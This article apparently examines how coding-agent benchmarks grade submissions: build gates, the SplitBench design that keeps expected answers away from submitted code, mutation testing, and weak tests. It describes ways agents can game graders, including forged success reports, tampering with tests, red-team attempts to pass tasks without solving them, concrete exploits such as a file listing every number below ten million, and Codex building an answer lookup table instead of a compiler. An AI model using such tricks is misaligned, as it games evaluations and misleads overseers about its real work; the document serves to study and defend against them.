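In the second stage, the grader first runs the complete original program on the source system and requires the agent to pass only the tests that succeed there. This is worth copying because the agent isn't penalized for tests that can't work in that environment, such as one that needs a website the grader blocks.

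### Good code behind a broken build file

The case for gates is that nobody can use an application that doesn't start, and an agent that can run the build itself should be able to notice the problem. But gates can score a nearly correct program below one that does almost nothing. Suppose one agent writes the parking service correctly but misspells a library's name in the build file, while another writes a service that answers 0 to every request. The first agent scores 0, and the second scores 0.25 because its service passes the test for a 20-minute stay.

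*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ability can be hidden in this way. The benchmark contains 224 web-service tasks in eight languages. The agent works in one container, and the grader builds and starts the service in another, then tests it with web requests. The agent receives a working setup for 132 tasks, but for the other 92 it must also write a Dockerfile, the list of instructions Docker uses to build an image. In those 92 tasks, the agent is told where to put the file and that the image must build and run the application.

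On these 92 tasks, the researchers report two rates:

- build rate = services that build and start ÷ all tasks
- conditional pass rate = services that pass every test ÷ services that build and start

Multiplying the build rate by the conditional pass rate gives the share of all tasks solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a build rate of about 78% and a conditional pass rate of about 80%, so it solved roughly 62%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got fewer than half of their services to start, but more than 80% of the services that started passed. These two models probably fall behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly because they write worse Dockerfiles, not worse services, which a ranking based only on the final result would not show.

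However, GPT-5 might pass fewer than 80% of the tasks if someone fixed its Dockerfiles, because the services that started may have been the simpler ones, with few libraries and no database, and their application code was probably easier too. Each model's conditional pass rate also covers a different set of tasks, so a model that starts only the 20 easiest services could look better than one that starts 70.

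The same selection distorts the failure categories in SCARFBENCH. On the 30 whole-application tasks, OpenCode got only two applications to start and Qwen CLI only three. Internal server errors account for 100% of both agents' test failures on these tasks, but too few applications started to show that this is a systematic weakness.

A direct way to check whether code that failed the compile or deploy gate would otherwise work is to grade it again with a working build file. ABC-Bench could do this for all 92 tasks, because its creators had working setup files and removed them to make the tasks harder. If a service then passes, only its Dockerfile was at fault. If it still doesn't start, the cause is less clear, since the agent may have chosen a library that the replacement file doesn't install. This score should be reported beside the main one as a diagnosis, because the agent didn't write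 the build file.

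## Deciding the verdict where submitted code cannot reach it

Test results can be untrustworthy even with a clean container and a fresh build, because the grader still has to run the agent's code. Suppose the parking service is a Python module and the hidden tests import it. The agent's code then runs in the same process as the tests and the expected prices, and can usually read and change both. If the process ends with the message "4 passed", the agent's code could have printed it without the tests passing.

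A stronger sandbox protects the computer from submitted code but leaves the tests exposed, because they are inside the sandbox too. Houlamy and colleagues point out that most known attacks on graders use only access that the benchmark grants. They cite BenchJack, a tool that automatically searches benchmarks for weaknesses. On nine of the ten well-known agent benchmarks it examined, it got almost full marks without doing the tasks. In November 2026 they presented SplitBench, a grading framework that keeps the expected answers and the final decision outside every environment where submitted code runs.

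### Six properties that a grader can lose

Houlamy and colleagues sort the known attacks into six classes. Each class breaks a different property that a trustworthy grader needs.

| Class of failure | Property that no longer holds | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluation information | The agent does not know the hidden tests or expected answers | Keep them out of every environment that the agent's code can read |
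| Forged observations | The recorded results describe what the program did | Compare returned values with expected ones, and ignore reports of success |
| Tampering with acceptance checks | The tests and tools are the ones the benchmark's authors wrote | Use original copies in an environment where the agent never worked |
| Cross-case interference | Each test's result depends only on that test | Start a fresh environment for each test case |
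| Malicious evidence | The grader can safely read what the submission returns | Limit the size and form of the returned data |
| Access-policy misuse | The agent uses the network only as the task requires | Allow only the destinations that the task needs |

Removing later project history and blocking network access guard against disclosure and access misuse while the agent works. The other classes of problem mostly concern the grading itself, and a benchmark can have all of them even if the agent's workspace is perfectly sealed.

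### The string-slice example

SplitBench's running example is a DeepSWE task involving ABS, a small scripting language with an interpreter written in Go. The agent has to add Python-style slicing with a step for strings and lists. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` must return "ace", and `[0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5][::-1]` must return the list in reverse order. In the original benchmark, a single Go test file contains the expressions, the expected values and the comparisons, and runs together with the agent's code.

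SplitBench divides this work among several places:

1. The agent changes the interpreter in its own container. It can try out any expressions it likes, but these trials do not count.
2. When the agent's container has stopped, SplitBench compares the interpreter's project directory with the original image and collects the changed files. It leaves out test files, compiled files and anything outside the directory. The container that does this has no network access and runs nothing from the workspace.
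3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the original image and builds the interpreter.
4. A trusted program outside these containers, called the Oracle, releases a list of expressions, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected results.
5. A small program called the adapter, in the same container as the interpreter, evaluates each expression and returns the type and value of the result. It compares nothing.
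6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has a permitted size and form.
7. The Oracle compares every value with the expected one. The submission passes only if all of them match.

SplitBench treats the adapter as untrusted because the submitted interpreter runs beside it and could take control of it. Forging a message that the tests passed would have no effect, because the Oracle never reads such messages. To forge data that the Oracle accepts, the submission would need the correct values for 109 expressions that it first sees during grading, and code that can produce those values usually implements the feature that the task asks for.

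Only the hidden data and a random seed that the operator chooses for each run have to stay secret. If an original test uses random inputs, the Oracle generates them from this seed, so an agent that has read all the grading code still cannot prepare the answers.

Some tasks don't require the grader to run anything. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to find the winning chess moves in a picture of a board and write them to a file. The Oracle reads the file and compares the moves.

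The separation takes extra code. For the slice task, the adapter has 301 lines and the Oracle 259, and together they replace 12 of the original tests.

### Fresh environments, strict limits and void attempts

SplitBench groups the 109 expressions into four cases, following how the original benchmark runs its tests. Each case runs in a new container, which starts from a snapshot of the finished build and is deleted when the case ends. Separate containers prevent the kind of interference that Houlamy and colleagues found was possible in a Terminal-Bench task. In that task, the agent writes one file that must work as both a Python program and a C program, and the original tests run both versions in the same environment. The Python version could interfere with the compiled C program, so a submission whose C version printed nothing could pass.

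The adapter may return only a single JSON value. SplitBench specifies in advance which fields this value can contain and how large each may be. It also records which case the data came from, so a submission cannot present one case's results as another's.

These limits protect the Oracle, which has to read data that a hostile program may have written. In an early version of one converted task, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number the submission reported, so a huge number could have exhausted the computer's memory. A reviewer found the mistake, and every Oracle now runs under a memory limit.

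Things can also go wrong without producing a wrong value:

| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The adapter crashes, runs out of time or uses too much memory | The case fails |
| The returned data has the wrong form, or makes the Oracle crash or hang | The case fails |
| The container software or other infrastructure breaks down | The attempt is void and has no verdict |

A crash inside the evaluation container has to count as a failure because the submission controls everything there. If a crash voided the attempt, a faulty program that crashed on inputs it couldn't handle would avoid a failing grade. A breakdown of the container software, like the full disk in Arjmandi's first grading pass, is not the agent's fault. The boundary is imperfect because an overloaded machine can make a correct program exceed its time limit, which SplitBench would record as a failure. An operator who suspects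 this can regrade the stored submission on an idle machine.

### Agreement with the original graders

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. Fourteen of the others needed something that SplitBench excludes by design:

- special system privileges or paths (5 tasks)
- a speed target (4)
- a process that the agent leaves running (3)
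- results outside any directory that SplitBench could collect (2)

The remaining eight had practical problems, such as excessive size or a reference solution that failed its own tests. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 converted the tasks at a median cost of about $10 each. A second agent reviewed each conversion and reported problems in 173 of the 180, including at least one security problem in 67, so converting a benchmark this way without review would be risky.

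To find out whether conversion changed the verdicts, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks and ran both graders on the same files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. The 18 disagreements had three causes:

| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The agent had changed test files or added tests that did not compile. The original grader ran these files, whereas SplitBench used the benchmark's own tests | 12 |
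| The tests crashed, but the original grader counted them as passed | 5 |
| The program's concurrent parts ran in a different order each time, so it passed only on some runs | 1 |

The comparison omits seven submissions that SplitBench rejected outright because two conversions failed to accept symbolic links (files that point to other files). If all seven counted as disagreements, the agreement rate would fall to 98.2%. The comparison also omits five tasks whose original tests check something that copying the files does not preserve, such as a server left running.

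The agreement between the graders shows that moving the comparisons out of the container hardly changes the results of agents that work normally. The verdicts can still be wrong, since both graders apply the same tests and accept many of the same wrong programs. The tasks also stayed about equally hard. Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 tasks in two runs under the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 both times under the original graders, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench, whose tighter network rules may have caused a few of its failures.

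### Results under attack

The converting agents also prepared 429 attacks, each for a particular task. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is weak evidence, because a converted task entered the collection only if it rejected all of its prepared attacks. The 230 is more informative, though it doesn't show how often agents cheat in practice, since these agents were told to look for weaknesses.

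In a second campaign to test the finished conversions, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each task without solving it, once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with the task's grading code as well. It did not have the hidden data either time.

| | With the design only | With the grading code too |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's own safeguards | 41 | 12 |
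| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| **Rejected by SplitBench** | **117 (84%)** | **126 (75%)** |
| Passed because the original tests were too loose | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a substitute for the required code | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The last row does not cover every part of SplitBench. The instructions forbade the attacker from escaping its container or attacking the network components or the host computer, because otherwise the model's safeguards stopped it. The researchers reviewed the code of those parts separately. Both conversion mistakes had survived the automated review, although a careful person would have seen them. One conversion did not grade the server the agent was supposed to set up, and a comment in another Oracle's code gave away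 the answer.

Houlamy and colleagues also ran the attacker against the original graders, where its safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 attempts that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. These 96 are too selective a sample to give a general success rate. The researchers then graded the same 71 submissions with SplitBench, which rejected 55. Because the files were identical, the difference in verdicts comes from the grading.

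### Weaker separations

Many benchmarks separate the tests from the submission less completely. Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE both use Harbor, a framework that can run tests in the agent's container or in a separate verifier container. Harbor recently added the Rewardkit Worker, which runs the submitted code inside the verifier under an unprivileged account.

| Arrangement | Where the expected answers are | What can still go wrong |
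|---|---|---|
| Tests in the agent's container (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Beside the submission and everything else the agent left behind | Altered tools, leftover processes and the submitted code can all affect the result |
| Separate verifier container (DeepSWE v1.1) | Beside the submission, on a clean system | The submitted code can affect the tests that run it |
| Unprivileged account in the verifier (Rewardkit Worker) | In the same container, behind file permissions | The protection depends on the permissions and on how each author uses the tool |
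| Split verification (SplitBench) | Outside the container | The submission can still return correct values by unintended means |

A separate verifier container is a large improvement over the agent's own container, because it discards the agent's background processes and changes to system tools. But the tests still run the submitted code in the new container, so it can still affect the verdict. The SWE-bench grader, for example, takes its verdict from the test log, which the patch can influence. A comment in its code describes this problem, and the grader detects misleading output only if the test command also exits with an error.

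Two studies that Houlamy and colleagues cite suggest how much risk remains. BenchShield, a tool that traces how agents can influence their scores, divides grader integrity into seven dimensions. For four of these, moving the tests to a separate environment would remove most of the routes of influence in its model. Zeng and colleagues moved the tests to a clean container and repeatedly strengthened them, but the strongest attacker that could read the tests succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks. That figure is not directly comparable with SplitBench's results because the attackers and tasks differed.

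With the Rewardkit Worker, submitted code runs under an account that should not be able to read the answers or change the tests. Adopting it probably takes less work than a full conversion, and Terminal-Bench has begun to do so. Each task's author still decides when to use the Worker and which results to trust, and a grader that accepts the submitted program's exit code as proof of success is still unsafe. All of a task's cases also share one container, so one can affect another.

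### What SplitBench leaves open

SplitBench checks the values a submission returns, not how it obtained them. In one of the three substitutions, the task was to add moving-window statistics to the data library narwhals, and the submission passed the calls on to pandas, which already calculates them. The Codex wrappers in *RepoMod-Bench* succeeded for the same reason. Tests of returned values cannot rule out such substitutions, so the specification and the environment must.

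The conversions also make an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench accepts the pass or fail result that the ordinary test program reports for each regression test, because there are thousands of these tests, too many to rewrite. A submission cannot pass by falsifying these reports alone, since the Oracle still checks the new feature by value. But a submission that adds the feature correctly and breaks an old one could hide the damage by falsifying the reports.

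SplitBench does not yet grade tasks whose result is a running service, which is its most serious limit for a grader with a deploy gate. It collects files, runs them in a container without network access, and accepts one set of returned data per case. A deploy gate needs a server that keeps running and answers a series of requests. SCARFBENCH and ABC-Bench therefore need a different way to protect the verdict.

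### A test driver outside the service

A grader can run the application in one container and the test driver, which sends requests and checks the responses, in another. The Apache Software Foundation's *Running and creating tests* describes this arrangement for a server called ATR, with Playwright tests in the second container and a Docker network connecting the two. Unlike Apache, which can trust its own server, a grader has to assume the submitted one may be hostile.

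For the parking service, the driver requests `/fee?minutes=100`, receives a number and compares it with 400. The expected price, the test script and the recorded result all stay outside the service's container. The service cannot gain anything by announcing that the tests passed, because the driver looks only at the price. How much this protects depends on the details:

| Danger | Does a separate driver prevent it? | Further precaution |
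|---|---|---|
| The service reads the expected answers | Yes, if the two containers share no files | Keep the tests out of the directory from which the grader builds the service |
| The service changes the tests or results | Yes, if it cannot control the driver or Docker | Allow the service to answer the driver but not to open connections |
| The service recognises a test request and returns a prepared answer | No | Use unpublished or random inputs |
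| One test affects the next | No, because the service keeps its data | Restart the service and restore its database for each scenario |
| A response harms the driver | No | Limit the size and duration of responses |
| The service's output affects the verdict through a shared log | No | Let only the driver write the results |

If an application needs 30 seconds to start, restarting it for each of the 62 tests of SCARFBENCH's blogging service would add 31 minutes. A faster approach is to run the read-only tests together and restart only after each test that changes something.

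Browser tests need special care because the driver opens pages that the agent wrote, and these pages can run code in the driver's browser. Playwright's *Docker* documentation recommends against using its container image to visit untrusted websites. By default, the image runs the browser as the root user, which turns off Chromium's sandbox. A grader should therefore run the browser under an ordinary account with the sandbox on.

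A more cautious design would combine the separate driver with SplitBench's Oracle. The driver would only operate the pages and report what they display. Another program, running apart from both the driver and the submitted code, would hold the expected values and compare the report with them. A page that took over the browser could then falsify the driver's report, but it could not read the expected values or write the verdict.

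In this design, the grader must also never calculate an expected value from something the submission reports, a rule SplitBench imposes on its converters. The improved DayTrader script described earlier breaks this rule because it reads the share price from the application's page and uses it to calculate how far the balance should fall. An application that wrongly shows a price of zero and charges only the $24.95 fee would pass. If the grader loads the test data itself and sets the price to $50, it can require the balance to fall by exactly $5,024.95.

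### Where SCARFBENCH's driver runs

Pavuluri and colleagues do not specify where SCARFBENCH's test driver runs. The grader is part of the ScarfBench CLI, a public command-line tool. Version 0.1.2 copies the benchmark's test scripts, Dockerfile and Makefile (a file of named commands) into the directory with the agent's code, then runs `make test` and saves all the output in one log. IBM describes the same procedure in its guide. Each application's Makefile therefore determines where the tests run.

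The other clues conflict about where the tests run. In another IBM guide, users start the application in Docker and then run the Python test script from the application's folder, which would put the driver on the host computer. But the ScarfBench CLI's installation instructions require only Docker and `make`, and mention Python only for one optional installation method. Since the tests are Python scripts and many need a browser, this suggests that they run in a container.

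The driver probably runs on the host, in the application's own container, or in a container that shares the network of one of these. The tests contact localhost:8080, which from a separate container on an ordinary Docker network would point to the driver's own container instead of the application. The exact location is unconfirmed. If the driver runs in the application's container, the submitted code could reach the tests and expected answers.

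Copying the original files over the agent's versions protects well against altered tests. The tool also takes the total number of tests from the benchmark's records, so a submission cannot raise its score by running fewer tests. A skipped test, such as the quote test in DayTrader's Spring version, therefore earns no credit. But replacing the build files can make legitimate changes fail. The build command that named the removed module `roster-ear` probably came from the grader, in which case the agent failed for simplifying the project.

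The tests are already in the source directory when the build starts, so if the Dockerfile copies that whole directory, the application's image will contain the hidden tests. Building the image first and putting the tests somewhere else would be safer.

Moving the driver alone would not secure the verdict, because version 0.1.2 decides all three gates by searching the log for certain phrases, and the log includes output from the submission's own build. This method can also misjudge honest submissions. If the log contains a summary of test results, the tool counts the application as deployed, even if every test failed because nothing responded. That might explain why some applications on port 9080 appeared to pass the deploy gate, if the published results came from a similar version.

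The tool also handles missing results differently from SplitBench. It marks a run as inconclusive if the application started but the log contains no test results, and notes "rerun needed" if the log ends while the grader is still waiting for the application. The leaderboard file has no place for either remark, so it shows both kinds of run with zero tests passed. Two changes would fix most of this. The driver could write its results to a file that the submission cannot reach, and the leaderboard could list runs without a verdict separately from failures.

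## Checking that the tests reject wrong programs

Keeping the verdict away from submitted code helps little if the tests accept wrong programs. Test authors can look for this problem before release by grading programs that they already know to be right or wrong. Four kinds of program are useful:

| Program | Required verdict | Parking service | What the check cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | The reference passes | Whether other correct programs pass |
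| Unchanged or empty submission | Fail | The empty directory fails | Whether a half-finished or faulty program fails |
| Mutants | Fail | Program A passes, so the tests are too weak | Whether the tests catch errors that nobody planted |
| Correct programs with other designs | Pass | Program B fails, so the tests demand too much | Whether designs that nobody tried would pass |

The first two checks are the usual control and take little work. The other two require extra programs, but only they reveal the two errors in the parking tests.

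### The mutation score

A mutant is a deliberately wrong version of a correct program, usually with one small change. A correct price function for the parking service could look like this in Python, where `ceil` rounds up so that every started hour counts:

```
def fee(minutes):
    if minutes < 0:
        raise ValueError
    if minutes <= 30:
        return 0
    hours = ceil((minutes - 30) / 60)
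    return min(1500, 200 * hours)
```

Suppose the test author makes five mutants and runs the four hidden tests on each:

| Mutant | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is no price limit | Rejected, because 600 minutes cost 2,000 |
| 2 | Only completed hours count | Rejected, because 100 minutes cost 200 |
| 3 | Negative numbers cause no error | Rejected, because −5 minutes cost 0 |
| 4 | Hours run from arrival, as in Program A | Accepted |
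| 5 | `minutes < 30` replaces `minutes <= 30` | Accepted |

The mutation score summarises such a trial:

- mutation score = mutants rejected ÷ (mutants tried − equivalent mutants)

Mutant 5 is an equivalent mutant, meaning it gives the same answer as the original for every possible input. It no longer counts a stay of exactly 30 minutes as free, but the function then calculates zero hours and returns 0 anyway. Equivalent mutants are left out of the total, so the score is 3 ÷ (5 − 1), or 75%.

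An author who forgot to exclude mutant 5 would get 60%. Adding a test that requests 80 minutes and expects 200 cents catches mutant 4, which raises the score to 100% if mutant 5 is excluded but only to 80% if it is included. The author might then look for a test that rejects mutant 5, but any such test would also reject the correct program, causing a false fail.

No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so someone has to judge whether each surviving mutant is equivalent. If the author wrongly dismisses mutant 4 as equivalent, the score rises to 100% even though Program A still passes.

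A mutation score for hidden tests should count a mutant as rejected only if it fails a test. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, count a mutant as killed if its output differs from the original program's output on at least one test. This is not enough for a grader, because a test can still pass when the output differs. In the DayTrader example, a Buy button that doesn't work leads to a different page from a working one, but the script accepts both pages.

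### Valid tests can still be weak

A test suite that accepts the reference solution may still reject few wrong programs. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 165 open-source applications. Coding agents wrote a complete test suite for each application from a detailed specification. The researchers then ran the tests on the original program and on an average of 74 mutants. They calculated the mutation score using only tests that the original program passed.

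| Agent's model | Tests that the original program passed | Mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites miss many more of the errors in the mutants than GPT-6 Astra's do, although the two models' suites look equally good when judged by the original program alone.

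In one task, the specification requires the `run` command to accept several file paths, but the mutant ignores the second. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that supplies two paths and checks both, which catches the error. GPT-5.6 Sol's test checks only one. Sol also wrote only about a fifth as many tests as the existing suites contain. Letting agents run the original program did not raise their mutation scores, so the difficulty was in deciding what to test rather than in finding the correct output.

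Egashira and colleagues' method for making these mutants is worth copying. They selected existing tests that covered the specification evenly. For each test, one agent changed the program to violate the requirement behind it, and another narrowed the change so that as few other tests as possible failed. Of the final mutants, 73% failed exactly one existing test. The method also rules out equivalent mutants, because a mutant that fails a correct test must behave differently from the original program. But the researchers discarded every mutant that its intended test did not reject, so the existing suites score 100% by construction, and that score does not measure the suites' strength.

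### How benchmarks apply the checks

SCARFBENCH is unusually strict in checking its tests against alternative designs, since each test suite must accept expert-written versions in three frameworks. But these versions are less independent than they seem because, according to Pavuluri and colleagues, the experts who wrote them also wrote the tests. If those experts read an ambiguous requirement the same way, all three versions will pass, and an agent that reads it differently will fail. The DayTrader scripts passed this check despite being too loose, which running them on a single mutant with a Buy button that does nothing would have revealed.

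In the review rounds of *Zero2Repo*, Yang and colleagues turn an agent's passing solution into several versions that deserve no credit. Some break a behaviour that the specification requires, some replace the work with an empty or hollow project, and some add a prohibited shortcut. The tests must reject all of these versions and accept the original project, adapted to the task's interface. The agent's solution also serves as a second correct design.

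These rounds uncovered a test suite that accepted a program performing input or output that the specification forbade, and a set of programming tools that contained the original project, where an agent could have looked up the right answers. Each task package includes a folder of wrong submissions with their expected scores, so the benchmark's maintainers can repeat the check whenever they change a test. Passing the check means that a suite rejects every wrong submission it was tried on, but this is little evidence that it would reject a new one.

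In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuild a program that they can run but not read. To create the tests, the researchers had an agent probe the original programs and record the programs' behavior. The resulting suites contain 248,853 tests for 200 tasks, too many for people to inspect one by one, so two automatic checks filter them.

The first is a linter, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns. It flags tests that

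- contain no check at all, or check only that the program exited without an error
- accept either of two outcomes
- look for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters
- catch an error and carry on as if nothing had happened
- check something only if a condition holds, and otherwise pass.

The DayTrader script, which accepts any page containing "order", "buy" or "confirmation", fits the second and third patterns. The agent had to revise the tests that the linter flagged.

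The second check runs each test on a dummy, a trivially wrong program. The linter and the feedback from this check reduced the average share of a task's tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The researchers then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed, which affected 24 tasks. Four leading models of early 2026 scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests than on tests written without these checks, but their ranking stayed the same.

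The linter checks the form of a test, not its content, so it would pass an exact comparison with a wrong value. Its rule against tests that accept alternative answers suits ProgramBench, where the original program gives one right answer to each input, but a plain-language specification often permits several. For the parking service, the rule would discourage a test that accepts either error code 400 or 422, although that test is fairer than one that accepts only 422.

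Deleting tests that the dummy passes can also remove useful ones. If the dummy for the parking service returned 0 for every request, it would pass the 20-minute test. Without that test, the suite would accept a program that charges for the first half hour but is otherwise correct, because it would still return the right prices for 100 and 600 minutes.

When ProgramBench appeared, there was little evidence on whether its tests would accept correct programs designed differently from the originals. None of the nine models that attempted the tasks passed a complete suite, so only the original programs had passed one in those runs. The researchers instead audited the tests for unreasonable demands. They found no test that used an undocumented option. In five tasks, the output could have depended on details such as rounding, but the tests did not check them.

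After auditing the released benchmark, Vetto built ProgramBench Vetted, a set of 50 new tasks in the same format. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the original tests. For each program, Vetto collects tests from up to 15 separate attempts by five models, runs them repeatedly to find unstable ones, and then removes tests that check the same behaviour as others. Duplicates would distort a partial score, because a feature with ten tests would count ten times as much as a feature with one. Other agents look for faults in the task, repair them, or try to earn credit without doing the work, and people make the final decision. More test writers should find more behaviour to check, although models with similar training may miss the same behaviour.

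### Released tests that accept unsolved work

SplitBench's converters tried four kinds of submission on every task: the benchmark's own solution, an unchanged workspace, mutants, and attacks on the grading. The solution had to pass and the unchanged workspace had to fail under both the original grader and SplitBench. The attacks had to fail under SplitBench. The mutants only had to get the same verdict from both graders, even if that verdict was a pass, because they were meant to show that the conversion had not altered the tests.

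Many weak tests therefore remained after the conversion. Houlamy and colleagues found that in at least 34 of the 180 converted tasks, the original tests accepted work that did not solve the task. One task asks the agent to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test passes if the right number appears anywhere in that file, so an attacking agent passed by writing every number below ten million.

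| Task | What the tests check | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the tokens in a dataset | The right number appears somewhere in the file | A file with every number below ten million |
| Remove scripts from web pages | 12 clean pages stay unchanged, and other pages count only if the filter succeeds | A filter that refuses every page with a script |
| Draw samples from a statistical model | The results, but only if the result files exist | A stub of the sampling library, without results |
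| Recover the internal numbers of a neural network | A condition that also holds for an empty row | One empty row |
| Render an image | A similarity score that accepts images of the wrong size | An image of one pixel |
| Save a geographic index and load it again | Saving and loading while the program keeps running | A reference to the index, which was still in memory |

All 34 tasks had passed the usual control, and ordinary mutants might not have exposed the flaw in the token test either. A program that skips a column or counts a word twice writes one wrong number, which the test rejects, so the test could have a mutation score of 100% and still accept the long file. To find such gaps, an author also has to try answers of the wrong form, such as missing, empty or enormous files. A simple fix is to require the file to contain exactly one number.

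The weak tasks include 29 of the 68 converted tasks from Terminal-Bench (43%), but only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE (4%). Many Terminal-Bench tasks produce a single file or a few lines of output, which are probably easier to fake than a new feature that the tests call with many inputs.

The number 34 is a minimum because the attacker had at most two attempts at each task, and the model's safeguards stopped some of those attempts. But the attacker succeeded on 20 of the 34 tasks only when it could read the grading code, so the number does not measure how often ordinary agents benefit from such gaps.

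### Mutants and experts in GameEngineBench

*GameEngineBench* combines several of these checks. Its 110 tasks ask agents to add a missing feature to a game built with Unreal Engine 5, and many of its tests run inside a complete game session. All reference solutions passed their tests in two separate grading runs. The researchers also made 567 mutants for 72 of the tasks and reviewed them to exclude equivalent ones. The tests rejected 550 of the mutants, or 97.0%.

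The 97% in *GameEngineBench* cannot be compared with the 55.5% of the best agent in *TestSuiteBench*, because the two scores come from different mutants. The *GameEngineBench* researchers had also used their mutants to find and repair weak tests, and they call the 97% an upper bound for new bugs. Most of the 17 surviving mutants passed because a check or its test data could not distinguish them from the reference.

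The mutants also show which tests a suite needs. In a multiplayer game, one copy of the game acts as the server and sends changes to the other players' copies. Of 67 mutants with errors in this exchange, the suites caught 65, and 51 of those failed only tests that checked another player's copy.

The agents' submissions confirm that full sessions catch errors the simpler tests miss. Of 493 submissions that passed all the simpler tests, 209 failed at least one test in a full session. Because these were real submissions, the researchers did not need to guess which errors agents make, but they could count only the errors the suite detected.

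Of the 1,114 tests, 1,032 are linked to requirements. These links cannot replace checking that the tests reject wrong programs, because a link records only what the test's author meant to test. The DayTrader script also belongs to a clear scenario but ignores most of its clauses.

To compare the grader with human judgement, two game-development experts reviewed 195 graded submissions against the specifications. Each reviewed more than 110, including 30 that both reviewed. They initially disagreed on three of those 30, because the specification was ambiguous or the behaviour was hard to interpret, but resolved all three through discussion. Their final judgements matched the grader's on every submission.

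This is good evidence that the grader seldom rejects correct work, but weaker evidence that it seldom accepts wrong work. Only 284 of the 1,210 submissions passed, so if the reviewed sample had the same pass rate, it contained about 46 accepted submissions. Even if one in 20 accepted submissions were wrong, a random sample of 46 would contain no wrong ones about 9% of the time. The sample also came from only 39 tasks, so it could not reveal faulty tests in other tasks. An expert reading the code can also miss the same subtle errors that the tests miss.

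### Mistakes that nobody planted

Mutants, which are programs with small planted errors, can only represent errors that a person or model thought of or that a set of editing rules can produce. Hamidi and colleagues examined how well mutants represent the mistakes of language models. They collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models, removed those that almost any test reveals, and kept the one that was hardest to detect for each programming task, which left 6,066. They then assembled small test suites that caught as many mutants as their whole pool of tests could.

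On average, these suites included an input that exposed the fault in only 32% of the faulty programs. They reported the fault in about 1–2% of them, mainly because models had written the expected results incorrectly. The 32% comes from deliberately difficult cases, so it does not describe typical errors. But it shows that a suite can do as well as possible on planted errors and still miss most of the hard errors that models make.

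Wrong programs from real agents are therefore a valuable addition to planted errors. A trial run might produce something like Program A, for example. Such programs are hard to recognise because the tests have accepted them, so someone has to notice the fault by other means. An author who repairs tests after studying trial runs should not use those runs for the published scores, because the repaired tests would be fitted to the mistakes in those runs. *GameEngineBench* revised its tests and instructions after trial runs by the same eleven agents it later evaluated. It then froze the tests, had every agent solve all 110 tasks again, and scored only the new submissions.

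## What behavioural tests fail to see

A test suite that rejects every mutant can still accept work that the client would reject. The tests may check each feature alone, although users combine features. If the task is to rewrite a program in another language, an agent that returns the original code will pass every behavioural test. Neither the program's responses nor its stored records show whether the next developer can understand the code.

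### Features that fail only in combination

Suppose the parking specification adds a 10% discount for weekend stays and applies the 1,500-cent limit after the discount. One test checks that 600 minutes on a weekday costs 1,500 cents, and another checks that 100 minutes on a weekend costs 360. A program that applies the limit before the discount passes both tests but charges 1,350 cents for 600 minutes on a weekend. The right price is 1,500, because the discount reduces 2,000 to 1,800 and the limit then reduces that to 1,500. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a suite that covers every feature can easily leave most combinations untested.

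*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents' scores drop when tests combine features. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel with 110,000. The agent receives a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which check features one at a time. It can run these tests any number of times. The grader then runs an average of 93 hidden tests that combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification states that the program must handle such combinations.

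The result for each submission is a gap:

- gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents passed nearly every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method used to choose which version of the program to develop further.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to a task's gap.

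### Cheating or ordinary bugs?

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the work the score should measure, as Codex clearly did in one run where it had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looks up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search method selected the table because its visible score was higher.

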